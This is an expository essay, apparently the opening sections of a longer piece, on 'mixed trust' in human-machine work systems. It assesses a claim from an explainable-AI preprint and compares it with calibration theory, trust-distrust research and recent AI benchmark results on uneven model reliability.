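# Mixed trust in complex human-machine work systems

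## What the claim says and which sources it cites

Mixed trust means trusting a machine for some tasks or situations and mistrusting it for others. The idea comes from the study of work systems. A work system, which some authors call a sociotechnical system, consists of the people, machines, procedures and organisation that together do a job, such as an airliner's crew, flight computers and checklists, and the airline's rules. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have asked when operators trust automated equipment and when they should. Operators may cause an accident by relying on a machine that cannot do the job, or lose useful help by rejecting a capable one.

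*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) makes a confident claim about what operators' trust normally looks like. Its four authors are Robert Hoffman and Jordan Litman of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University and Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition. They wrote the preprint for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Explainable AI (XAI) systems give users some account of how they work or why they produced a particular output, and the preprint discusses how to measure whether such an account helps. In its model, a good explanation improves the user's understanding of the system, or mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Testing an explanation therefore requires measuring trust, and the claim about mixed trust appears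 in the section on how to do that.

The passage makes three claims of different strength. The first is that people "always" have some mixture of justified and unjustified trust, and of justified and unjustified mistrust, in computer systems. The second is that a user "might" trust an AI system for certain tasks and goals while mistrusting it for others. The third is that such a division of trust is "undoubtedly the norm in the human-machine relation" when the sociotechnical work system is complex. The first claim is about whether people's trust and mistrust are justified, while the other two are about whether their attitudes differ from task to task. A pilot whose trust varies by task could be right about every task, and would then have no unjustified trust. A novice could trust a machine for every task, rightly for some and wrongly for others, and would then have no mistrust. Either person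 would be a counterexample to "always". Neither would refute the third claim, since a norm allows exceptions, and that is the claim worth testing.

The claim is also empirical, and the preprint contains no data on it. The preprint reports two small original studies. In one, 35 people at a DARPA meeting judged which questionnaire items belong in a scale of satisfaction with explanations. In the other, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Neither study measured how operators' trust varies across tasks. The support for "undoubtedly" therefore has to come from the two works cited at the end of the sentence, "Hoffman et al. 2014" and "Sarter et al. 1997", one of which is hard to find.

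### Trust, mistrust and reliance

A pilot might trust the autopilot to hold altitude but not to handle a late runway change, in which air traffic control assigns a different runway shortly before landing and the crew must quickly set up a new approach.

Trust here means the pilot's expectation that a machine will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the pilot has something to lose. For example, the pilot wants level flight, cannot be certain of getting it, and would be in danger if the aircraft drifted into another's path. Mistrust is the expectation that the machine will fail or mislead the pilot at a given task. A pilot who has never seen this autopilot handle a runway change may have no expectation either way, and so would lack trust in it for that task without mistrusting it.

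Hoffman and colleagues list "mistrust" and "distrust" as varieties of negative trusting but do not say how they differ. Some evidence suggests that negative attitudes should be measured separately. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then fill in a trust questionnaire. Its designers meant it to measure a single quantity, but the answers fitted two better, trust and distrust. This is limited support for mixed trust, because negatively worded questions often cluster together on account of their wording alone, and a person can score on both scales without trusting the AI for some tasks and distrusting it for others.

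Reliance means acting on the machine's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the pilot feels. Over-reliance is relying on the machine where it is wrong or unfit for the task, as when the pilot leaves the autopilot to fly an approach to the old runway. Under-reliance is failing to use the machine where it would have helped, as when the pilot holds altitude by hand, badly, during a busy climb. Trust and reliance often go together, but they need not. A pilot who mistrusts the autopilot in a runway change may leave it on anyway, because both hands are busy with the radio and the charts. Hoffman and colleagues write that a user who mistrusts an AI system may still "rely on it with caution". Another pilot may trust the autopilot completely and fly by hand to stay in practice.

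They also describe the shortest possible trust questionnaire, which asks whether you trust the machine's outputs and whether you would follow its advice. They label the second question "reliance", though strictly it asks about an intention. A pilot's answer on the ground is a prediction of what that pilot will do in the air, so an experimenter who wants to know about reliance has to observe what the pilot does.

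### Who trusts what, and for which task

A full statement of trust specifies who trusts, what that person trusts, and for which task. "The pilot trusts the autopilot" leaves out the task. If T(person, machine, task) stands for a level of trust, then T(pilot, autopilot, holding altitude) is high and T(pilot, autopilot, late runway change) is low. The pilot is neither inconsistent nor undecided, because the two levels are for different tasks. The level also depends on the person, since a captain with years on the aircraft type and a newly qualified first officer may expect different things of the same equipment.

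Hoffman and colleagues write of tasks or goals "in certain contexts or problem situations", so the third place includes the situation as well as the function. For example, holding altitude in calm air counts separately from holding it in violent turbulence.

A single overall score can therefore mislead. If asked how far they trust the autopilot, our pilot might answer "moderately", which is false of both tasks and would not tell anyone when the pilot will take over. Somewhat oddly, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues' own questionnaire has this gap. It appears in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of the preprint, and asks users to rate eight statements on a five-point scale. One statement includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and none distinguishes one task from another. The paper does suggest repeating selected questions after individual trials,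 which would recover some of the variation if the trials covered different tasks.

### Four combinations

Whether trust is justified depends on the machine's actual competence at the task. Crossing the pilot's attitude with that competence gives four combinations.

| | The autopilot is competent at the task | The autopilot is not competent at the task |
|---|---|---|
| **The pilot trusts it** | Justified trust: the pilot expects it to hold altitude in normal flight, and it does | Unjustified trust: the pilot expects it to hold altitude in turbulence too strong for it |
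| **The pilot mistrusts it** | Unjustified mistrust: the pilot expects it to mishandle a late runway change, but this model copes well | Justified mistrust: the pilot expects it to mishandle a late runway change, and this model does |

The two entries in the bottom row describe the same pilot with the same expectation but different equipment. A questionnaire can't show whether mistrust is justified unless someone also tests the machine on each task.

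The word "justified" is ambiguous in the 2018 passage. It can mean that the machine deserves the trust or that the person has good reasons for it. Hoffman and colleagues observe that some users accept what a computer tells them because it comes from a computer, while others want empirical grounds. A pilot who trusts an excellent autopilot only because it is a computer has justified trust by the table's standard, but no good reason for it. The table's standard is easier to apply to accidents and experiments, where the machine's performance is on record but the operator's reasons often are not.

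People also move between the combinations. The preprint follows an imaginary user of a deep net, a program that learns from examples to classify things such as images. The user starts out sceptical, receives a good explanation and arrives at justified trust. The net then makes a mistake that no human would make. This is an automation surprise, an event in which a machine acts, or fails to act, against its operator's expectation. The user now doubts every classification, including the good ones, which is unjustified mistrust. More explanations and trials may restore the user's trust. In this story one error lowers trust in everything the net does, whereas a person with separate levels of trust for separate tasks would not react this way. The preprint does not discuss this tension.

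The 2018 version separates what is normal from what is ideal. Normally, people hold some of all four combinations. Ideally, with experience, a user comes to trust the computer for certain tasks in certain contexts and "appropriately mistrusts" it for others. The ideal is still mixed trust, but without the unjustified parts. The 2023 version drops the sentence about the ideal. The next sentence, on how a user can rely on the computer with confidence only "if this trusting relation is achieved", therefore directly follows the description of the norm, which makes the normal state seem like the goal. The 2018 wording better reflects what the authors mean.

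Both versions then state that appropriate reliance "presumably" depends on appropriate trust. Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Two views compete with the account by Hoffman and his co-authors. The first is that a person's trust should match the machine's capabilities, a match that the literature calls calibration. Lee and See (2004) set out this view in *Trust in Automation*, and McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. The second is that trust explains little about reliance, because other things largely decide whether people use a machine.

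### The missing 2014 reference

"Sarter et al. 1997" is "Automation surprises", a handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings that draws largely on airline cockpits. The preprint's reference list gives it in full. "Hoffman et al. 2014" matches no entry in the list, which has eight works with Hoffman as first author, dated from 1989 to 2018.

*Measures for explainable AI* changes the sentence slightly, to "in complex human-machine work systems, this is undoubtedly the norm", and cites Sarter et al. 1997 and Hoffman et al. 2013. The 2013 work is "Trust in automation", a column in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* by Hoffman, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Al Underbrink about how people's trust in machines shifts with context.

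So either "2014" was a mistake for "2013", or the authors had another work in mind and later replaced it. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014), a column in the same magazine, fits the name and year. It discusses the Patriot air defence missile, which shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003. But its subject fits the citation poorly, because it concerns crews whom the US Army had taught to trust the weapon without question. That is close to the opposite of mixed trust, although one could cite it as a case of unjustified trust.

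Other work from the same group does not settle the matter. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long literature review for the same DARPA programme, lists one 2014 work with Hoffman as first author: *Accelerated Expertise*, a book on training people to high proficiency and an unlikely source for a statement about trust. The review's bibliography includes the 2013 column but not the Patriot one. It also includes a 2014 article on human-machine teamwork that Hoffman co-wrote, but Johnson is the first author, so the citation would read "Johnson et al."

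The best clue is that Hoffman and colleagues get other years wrong in the preprint. In the text they cite Greeno 1977, Staggers and Norcio 1992 (misspelling the second name) and Berry and Broadbent 1984, but the reference list has these authors only under 1983, 1993 and 1988. In the journal version, all three citations match the years in the list. A change from "Hoffman et al. 2014" to "Hoffman et al. 2013" fits this pattern well. They could have misdated the 2013 column even though they cite it correctly a few paragraphs earlier, since they give both the right and the wrong year for Staggers and Norcio within a single section of the preprint.

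The most likely explanation is therefore that 2014 is a slip for 2013; a reference to the Patriot column is much less likely. This is inferred from the pattern of errors, and no correction or statement by the authors confirms it. A full 2014 reference could still appear in *Measuring Trust in the XAI Context* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2021), a separate preprint by the same four authors with the same title as the section containing the claim.

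If the slip explanation is right, the claim's only sources are an earlier column by the same first author and a 1997 handbook chapter. These are weak support for the word "undoubtedly". The chapter is by other researchers, but it is about how automation surprises people, which relates only indirectly to mixed trust.

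## The case that mixed trust is normal

There is a substantive argument for the claim, although the citations give little support for "undoubtedly". Robert Hoffman and co-authors developed the argument in a 2009 magazine column on trust in computer networks, the 2013 column "Trust in automation" and a 2017 book chapter, "A Taxonomy of Emergent Trusting in the Human-Machine Relationship".

### From uneven machines to divided trust

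No machine is equally good at everything its users ask of it. Weather radar, for example, gives a good picture of heavy rain nearby, but at long range its beam passes above shallow snow and misses it. When it misses the snow, the radar is working as designed but outside its competence envelope, the range of tasks and conditions within which it performs well.

*The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* (Hoffman, Lee and colleagues, 2009) describes novices who assume that computers are infallible and are at a loss when one gives feedback that seems wrong. The paper calls this swift trust, which a person gives at once because of the trustee's authority or because there is no time to check. As people use the machine in different circumstances, their trust comes to depend on the circumstances.

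People also use the same machine output for different goals. A forecaster telling the public to carry an umbrella needs much less precision from the radar than one telling an airport when snow will reach the runway, so the same picture may be good enough for the first forecaster and useless to the second.

If a system's competence varies by task, and users notice this and have different goals, then they should trust it more for some tasks than for others, and their trust should change as they learn. The claim concerns complex work systems in particular because they have more functions that users can trust to different degrees.

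This is a good argument, though the step about experience is weaker than it looks. Hoffman and colleagues themselves point out that people can sometimes see how well a machine performs only while they are relying on it. A forecaster who stopped using a computer model's snow forecasts after a bad winter will not notice if the model improves. They also describe threshold effects, in which people keep relying on a machine to the same degree while their trust gradually changes, then abruptly change how much they rely on it. So users don't get a fair sample of the machine's performance.

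Workers also do not necessarily understand what they see. The 2009 column presents several "laws" of cognitive work, which are generalisations it does not test. One is that workers form a mental model of their technology whether or not anyone gives them the information for a good one. Another, named Mr. Weasley's Law after a Harry Potter character, is that workers develop both unjustified trust and unjustified mistrust when they cannot see what governs the technology's behaviour. If these laws are right, experience will lead workers to trust their technology in some respects and mistrust it in others, but often without good reason.

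The conclusion may also follow from how trust is defined. In the column, Hoffman and colleagues report a consensus that trust is an assessment of a trustee's capabilities, and that its outcome is often a judgement about "what particular roles and tasks the trustee can be counted upon to accomplish". If trust is defined task by task, we learn little from the conclusion that people's trust differs from task to task. The argument assumes that people judge each task separately, but whether they do is a factual question. One bad snow forecast might also make them doubt the radar's picture of rain.

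### Kinds of trust

The 2009 column contains a table of seven trust relations, which apply to people as well as machines. Set beside the definition of mixed trust, they look like this:

| Kind of trust | What the user expects of the machine | Is it mixed trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust, or faith | Its actions are correct | No |
| Skeptical trust | Some of its actions may be correct | Only if the doubts attach to particular tasks |
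| Circumscribed trust | Its actions are correct for now, or for one class of functions | Yes, if the user mistrusts it for other functions |
| Contingent trust | Its actions are correct in some circumstances | Yes, if the user mistrusts it in others |
| Antitrust | It will fail, frustrate and need workarounds, though some actions may be correct | Unclear |
| Swift trust | The user has to take its actions as correct, because the situation is urgent | No |
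| Swift antitrust | Any of its actions may be wrong, and it will mislead | No |

The 2013 column uses different labels. Absolute and conditional trust correspond roughly to faith and contingent trust in the table. The others are default, deliberate, expert and negative trust, which have more to do with where an attitude comes from and whether it is positive or negative. A forecaster who accepts a new radar display because the weather service installed it trusts it by default. One who compares it with rain gauges for a month before deciding shows deliberate trust. A forecaster with twenty years' practice, who knows at what distance the radar starts to miss snow, has expert trust. Negative trust covers mistrust and related attitudes.

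These distinctions help because people can rely on a machine in the same way for different reasons. The forecaster with default trust and the one with expert trust may both act on today's radar picture, but only the expert is likely to ignore it when the snow is far away. However, a list of kinds cannot show how common each one is. Only two of the seven relations in the 2009 table are clearly forms of mixed trust, and the table would look the same if nearly all operators had faith in their machines.

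### The forecasters who answered "Never!"

The closest thing to field evidence in these texts comes from weather forecasters. Expert forecasters often immediately answered "Never!" when researchers asked them, "Do you trust your technology?" The 2009 column cites *A Method for Eliciting, Preserving, and Sharing the Knowledge of Forecasters* (Hoffman, Coffey and colleagues, 2006) for this. That project aimed to preserve expertise that weather services lose when forecasters retire or change jobs, so trust was a side issue.

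Taken literally, "Never!" is evidence against mixed trust, since it expresses mistrust of everything. In 2009, Hoffman and his co-authors presented the answer as an example of antitrust, which they equated a few paragraphs later with unjustified mistrust. In the 2013 column, they treated the same answer as a sign of expertise. The later interpretation is more plausible, because people who make forecasts from radar, satellites and computer models all day plainly rely on them for something. "Never!" then probably means "never without checking", a policy for using the tools that could apply equally to all of them.

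Part of the problem is that the question names no tool or task. Forecasters' behavior while they work is a better source. For *An Integrated Model of Macrocognitive Work and Trust in Automation*, a 2013 symposium paper, Hoffman went back to the records of expert forecasters' reasoning from the 2006 project. He found cases in which forecasters made major revisions to their plans in connection with justified mistrust of the technology, and many in which they were working out what the equipment, especially the radar, was showing them.

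This is better evidence for mixed trust than the interview answer, because a forecaster who has to revise a plan over doubts about the technology had presumably been relying on it until then. But Hoffman does not report how many forecasters or episodes were involved, or how he established that the mistrust was justified, and he was coding his own project's records with his own model. Forecasters are also unusually well placed to learn where their tools fail, because the weather soon shows whether a forecast was right, whereas an operator whose machine fails once in ten years has little chance to learn this.

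### "Trusting" instead of trust

Hoffman prefers the verb "trusting" to the noun "trust". In the symposium paper, he observes that existing models usually treat trust as a state and try to estimate its level. In his own model, trusting emerges from several parallel activities that affect one another.

The model combines two older ones. One is about sensemaking, in which people fit what they observe into a "frame", a provisional account of what is going on, and then question, keep or replace it. The other is about replanning, which Gary Klein calls "flexecution" because people adjust their goals while they carry out the plan. Hoffman applies both models to the world and to the technology. A forecaster therefore has to make sense of both the storm and the radar, and adjust both the forecast and how to use the radar. Questions of trust arise between the two kinds of sensemaking. For instance,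 a gap in the rain on the screen could be a gap in the storm or a fault in the picture. Questions of reliance arise between the two kinds of replanning, as when the forecaster decides to wait for ground reports before issuing a warning.

On this account, a trust score taken at the end of a shift misses most of what happened. The forecaster may have doubted the radar at nine, found a reason for the strange picture at ten and relied heavily on the radar by noon. In the 2009 column, Hoffman and colleagues accept that trust can be "temporarily stable", but argue that people have to maintain it. The 2018 preprint applies the same idea to AI systems that explain themselves. It treats the user's trust as always exploratory, with the aim of reaching an expectation that suits the context rather than a fixed value.

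Others have taken a similar line. In *Trusting Automation*, Erin Chiou and John Lee argue that design should aim "to support a process of trusting" rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it. Lee also co-wrote the 2004 paper that made calibration the standard view. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) contrasts Hoffman's kind of account with lists of the factors that influence trust and with proposals to design trust into systems.

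It is easy to agree that trust changes, but the model is hard to falsify because its loops have no fixed start or end and attention can move between them in any order. Hoffman does report that forecasters tended to question a frame before they kept it, as the model predicts. That result concerns sensemaking, however, and would hold even if the forecasters trusted all their tools equally.

The process view is also a separate claim from mixed trust. A user's trust could rise and fall every hour while staying equal across tasks, making it dynamic but not mixed. Or a forecaster's trust in the radar for rain and mistrust of it for distant snow could have remained unchanged for twenty years. Evidence that trust changes over time therefore doesn't show that it differs by task, and the two need separate measurements.

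### Trust and distrust in one relationship

Management researchers had made a similar argument about people. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed that one person in a relationship can trust and distrust the other at the same time. They argued against the assumption that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale.

Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, explain that trust and distrust can vary separately. Trust depends on whether a person expects beneficial actions from the other party, and distrust on whether the person expects harmful ones. Low trust shows as a lack of hope and confidence, while high distrust shows as wariness and vigilance. A person may neither trust nor distrust a new colleague they know nothing about. When trust and distrust are both high, people pursue the opportunities in a relationship while continually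 monitoring its risks.

Suppose a restaurant owner buys fish from a supplier whose fish is excellent but whose invoices are often wrong. The owner orders every week and checks every bill. This is mixed trust by task, because the owner trusts the supplier to provide good fish and distrusts the supplier's billing. The distinction drawn by Lewicki and his co-authors also allows trust and distrust towards the same task. The owner might expect the fish to be better than anyone else's and also expect one delivery a year to make customers ill. The Hoffman argument needs only cases where trust is mixed by task.

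The second kind is difficult to tell apart from moderate trust combined with high stakes. An owner who expects 51 of 52 deliveries to be fine, but would be ruined by the other one, has reason both to order and to inspect. The owner's estimate of the risk and the size of the possible loss explain both actions without assuming two attitudes. To show that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, researchers would have to find that they have different causes or effects. Peters and Visser report that a study of online banking suggested such a difference, in which trust might predict whether customers intend to use the service and distrust might predict how closely they monitor it. The banking researchers had not tested this, because they had used the intention to use the service as the outcome for both.

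Peters and Visser do list findings in favour of two dimensions. The most relevant concerns the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation. Five of its twelve statements are about distrust, and researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add them to the rest. Spain and colleagues found that two related factors described the answers better than one. Scharowski and Perrig later found much the same in the large study of AI described in the previous section. Scharowski and Perrig (2023) had already raised the obvious worry in the title of *Distrust in (X)AI*, which asks whether distrust is a "Measurement Artifact or Distinct Construct".

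The theory is not generally accepted in its own field. Eight years after the original article, *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) presented it as one of three current models, alongside the single scale and a model in which trust changes form as a relationship develops. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) still described work on distrust in organisations as lacking coherence. Peters and Visser, who support the theory, concede that there are still few empirical tests and that much of the work on it repeats common sense.

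Unlike a supplier who pads invoices, a radar that misses snow has no intentions, so trust in machines may differ from trust in people. The 2009 column warns against applying findings about trust between people directly to automation, although it adds that people often treat technology as a social actor. The 1998 theory therefore shows that a person can coherently trust and distrust at once, but only studies of operators can establish how often they feel that way about machines.

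### Three meanings of "the norm"

"Mixed trust is the norm" can mean that people rely on a machine for some tasks and not for others, that they trust and distrust it at the same time, or that their trust ought to be mixed. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about reliance is close to trivial, because every machine with more than one function has users who leave some functions alone. Usage logs would be enough to prove this but not to explain it, since employers' rules, workload, habit and users' own skill all affect what people use. Suppose a computer model is right 90% of the time about both rain and snow, while a forecaster working alone is right 95% of the time about rain but 70% about snow. If all errors are equally serious and the forecaster has to pick one source, it makes sense to follow the model on snow and ignore it on rain. The forecaster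 then relies on the model for only one of the two tasks, despite trusting it equally on both.

The claim about what people ought to do is also nearly trivial in one form, because a person whose attitudes are all justified has, by definition, mixed trust in any machine that is competent at some tasks and not at others. It is less obvious that drawing such distinctions helps people do better in practice, since the distinctions take time to learn and attention to apply. A forecaster with two minutes to issue a tornado warning may do better with a crude rule. An experimenter could test this by telling some operators how reliable a machine is at each task and others only how reliable it is overall, then comparing how well the two groups perform with it.

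The remaining claim is that operators normally trust and mistrust the same machine at the same time, which is what Hoffman and his co-authors seem to mean. A weak version of this claim is also easy to satisfy, because complex systems have many functions. Suppose an operator uses twenty functions, has a one-in-ten chance of mistrusting each, independently of the others, and trusts the rest. The probability of mistrusting at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For an operator with only two functions, the probability of trusting one and mistrusting the other is 18%. So mixed trust could be "the norm" in complex systems even if people trusted nearly everything. Slips in answering have the same effect. If people who trust all twenty functions tick the wrong end of the scale one time in ten, about 88% of them will appear to have mixed trust.

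A test of the stronger version would have to ask each operator about each function separately, and ask more than once so that slips average out. The researcher could then split the ratings into parts:

T(p, t) = m + a(p) + b(t) + c(p, t) + error

Here T(p, t) is person p's trust in the machine for task t, and m is the average over all people and tasks. a(p) is how trusting that person is in general, b(t) is how far everyone's trust in the machine at that task lies above or below the average, and c(p, t) is specific to that combination of person and task. If mixed trust is normal in a meaningful sense, b and c should account for much of the variation in trust. If people mostly carry one general attitude towards the machine, a should account for most of it. Large values of b and c are not sufficient, because a pilot who rates one function at 5 out of 5 and another at 4 has varied trust but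 mistrusts neither. Many operators would also have to rate some functions that matter to their work below neutral and others above it.

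## The view that trust should match reliability

Ratings of each function would show how operators' trust varies, but not how much they should trust each one. On the calibration view, people should trust a machine as much as its capabilities warrant. Bonnie Muir (1987) set out an early version of this view in *Trust between Humans and Machines, and the Design of Decision Aids*. Muir extended psychologists' models of trust between people to machines and recommended ways to bring users' trust into line with what an aid can do, which means lowering it when the aid is poor.

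Ten years later, *Humans and Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, 1997) distinguished the use of automation from three ways it can go wrong. "Use" meant an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" meant over-reliance on automation, and "disuse" meant neglect of helpful automation. "Abuse" meant that designers or managers automated a function without enough regard for the effect on the people who work with it.

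According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse because designers often overlook how rare the hazard is. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and a warning system catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The system is right 99% of the time, but in 1,000 checks it sounds about eleven times, and ten of those alarms are false. Its operator should trust its silence completely and doubt its alarms, and the 99% figure doesn't help anyone decide what to do when it sounds. Better calibrated trust would not solve the problem, because whoever set the alarm's threshold is responsible for it.

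### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See gave the view its standard form. They plot trust against the machine's capability and draw a diagonal line where the two match. Trust above the line is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust below it is what they call distrust, which may lead to disuse. This is an unusual sense of "distrust", because a pilot who gives the autopilot a 90% chance of holding altitude, when the true figure is 99%, counts as distrusting it despite expecting it to succeed. A pilot who rightly expects it to mishandle a late runway change is on the diagonal, and so perfectly calibrated, even though the pilot mistrusts it for that task.

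Besides calibration, Lee and See define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a machine's accuracy ranges from 50% to 100% while the user's trust only moves between 70% and 80%, resolution is poor. Specificity can be functional or temporal. When functional specificity is high, trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes instead of the whole system. When temporal specificity is high, trust changes from moment to moment with the machine's capability, including when the situation makes the machine better or worse.

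Someone whose trust matches a system's capability at every level also has perfect resolution, so calibration and resolution can differ only when calibration is measured as an average. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is well calibrated but has no resolution. AI systems can show a similar difference. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* compares AI agents' confidence with their results. The match between confidence and accuracy has improved noticeably in recent models, but their ability to tell the tasks they will solve from those they won't has followed different trends on different benchmarks. A user who adopted the confidence of a well-calibrated agent with poor resolution would be about right on average but wouldn't know which answers to check.

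To place a person on the diagram, a researcher also needs to measure trust and capability on the same scale, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 cannot be compared directly with a percentage for capability. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking users how likely the machine is to be right. Ordinary ratings can still give some evidence of resolution, because this only requires checking whether they rise and fall with the machine's performance.

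### An aid that is right 91.5% of the time

Suppose a customs officer classifies 1,000 parcels with an aid. The aid is right on 95% of the 900 routine parcels and 60% of the 100 unusual ones, or 91.5% overall. The officer working alone is right on 85% of each kind.

| What the officer does | Routine parcels right | Unusual parcels right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 765 | 85 | 850 |
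| Always follows the aid | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Follows the aid on routine parcels only | 855 | 85 | 940 |

An officer who knows only the aid's overall record, and whose trust matches it, will always follow the aid, because 91.5% is better than 85%. That single level of trust is accurate, but the officer still gets 25 more parcels wrong than necessary.

For this decision, specificity matters more than calibration. A more accurate figure would not help. An officer who believed that the aid was right 99% of the time would behave in the same way and also get 915. Another officer puts the aid at 88% on routine parcels and 70% on unusual ones. Both figures are wrong, and together they imply an overall accuracy of 86.2%, which is more than five points too low. This officer still gets 940, because each estimate is on the correct side of 85%.

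The officer also has to recognise an unusual parcel before knowing the answer. Let h be the share of unusual parcels that the officer spots and f the share of routine parcels that the officer wrongly takes for unusual. Then:

Parcels right = 915 + 25h − 90f

Dividing trust by task helps people only if they can tell the tasks apart at the time. An officer who spots 80% of the unusual parcels and mistakes 10% of the routine ones for unusual gets 926 parcels right. One who spots every unusual parcel but also sets aside 250 routine ones gets 915 right, the same as by following the aid blindly.

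Even the officer who gets 940 right makes 45 errors on routine parcels by following the aid. Each of those errors, examined alone, counts as over-reliance, yet no rule that depends only on the type of parcel would do better. Lee and See describe a similar argument by Neville Moray that an operator who misses an occasional failure may be monitoring optimally, given the time and effort constant checking would take. So an investigator can't conclude from an accident alone that the operator trusted the machine too much.

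### Learning what a machine can do

The officer could easily arrive at the single figure by learning from results without sorting the parcels. In a time-series analysis by Lee and Moray (1994), a first-order differential equation described how operators' trust changed over time. In its simplest form, such an equation is:

dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

T is the person's trust, C is the machine's current capability, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly trust adjusts to capability. After a lasting change in capability, trust closes about 63% of the gap in time τ. A model of this type explained 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. If capability changes over periods much shorter than τ, trust settles near the average capability. Unusual parcels turn up one at a time among routine ones, so the trust of an officer who learned this way would stay close to 91.5% for a whole career.

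To do better, the officer has to keep a separate estimate for each kind of parcel. That takes more data, because the more finely people divide a machine's tasks, the less evidence they have about each. After 100 parcels, the officer has seen about ten unusual ones. An aid that is right 60% of the time on these has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight of the ten right. Roughly one officer in six would therefore think the aid nearly as good as they are on unusual parcels, or better.

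People can also learn about a machine without watching it succeed and fail. Lee and See distinguish information about performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Muir had predicted that trust in machines would develop as it does between people, from predictability through dependability to faith. Muir and Moray (1996) later found the reverse order, with faith important early on. Lee and See's explanation is that operators often read what a machine is for before they see it do anything. A note saying that the aid's designers built it for ordinary household goods would give our officer reason to doubt its output on an antique sextant before it had made a mistake.

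Some evidence suggests that such knowledge helps. In a study by Masalonis (2000), training improved air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids whose reliability depended on the situation. Riley (1994) found that people will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand. In other experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error did. That makes sense if operators care about knowing when a machine will fail, since they can work around a constant error.

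When people form their trust in a machine through experience, it often departs from the machine's average reliability. Trust tends to reflect the machine's worst behaviour, and poor early performance lowers it even after the machine improves. Several studies found a level of reliability below which trust falls steeply, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%. Lee and See conclude that no single level produces distrust, because trust also depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on what people expected. The view that trust should match reliability therefore sets a standard that people can miss in systematic ways, and it describes their actual trust poorly.

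A theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), restates the process for AI. The system gives the user cues, such as accuracy figures or a highlighted part of an image. The user interprets these cues and forms perceptions of the system's performance, process and purpose. These perceptions lead to attitudes, including trust, and then to behaviour. General beliefs about machines matter most at the start, when the user knows little about the specific system. The paper predicts that users will calibrate their trust better if they combine their own subject knowledge with relevant information from the system.

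Separating cues from perceptions is useful because trust can go wrong at either point. The system may give no sign that a case is unusual, or the user may misread the sign it gives. The paper cites a study by Ehsan and colleagues (2024) in which novices trusted an AI system's numerical output simply because it was numerical. It also describes "all-or-none thinking", the belief that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error. Users who think this way will find it hard to keep trusting a machine for one task after it fails at another, however good their information is.

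### How uneven current AI systems are

Current AI models are better at some tasks than others, so a single level of trust is not enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Several models got it wrong, although frontier models have reached gold-medal standard in a programming contest and contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

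The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family. With four tries, they reached 100% on the benchmark's measure of whether a model can solve a family at all, so their failures were mostly inconsistency on questions they could answer.

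The errors were also concentrated in certain kinds of task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, by the counts in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects another 23%. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text questions.

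These figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet such failures, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. But that choice makes the benchmark a good illustration of how hard unusual cases are to spot. The customs officer would probably set aside the parcels that look difficult to a person. If the aid fails on parcels that look easy, the officer's h will be low, and so will the benefit of dividing trust.

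The lapses also limit how much specificity can help. Users can learn to doubt a model's counting and still trust its algebra, but when a model answers the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, no division of its tasks will separate the two answers. Users can then at best estimate accurately how likely the model is to be right and decide whether that probability is high enough, which is ordinary calibration.

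A model's lower accuracy on some tasks is not always a reason to rely on it less for them, because people may be less accurate on those tasks too. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning about scenes in which something moves. People were right on 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% of questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on relations and 85.6% on thresholds. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. The model did worse on threshold questions, but its lead over people was about twice as large there, so a user who relied on it less for those questions would lose its help where they need it most.

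The two benchmarks together also suggest that "visual tasks" is too broad a category for deciding when to trust a model. Models fail most at visual perception on *Humanity's First Exam*, but the best models judge spatial relations better than people do on *FlowBench*.

### One ideal value or many

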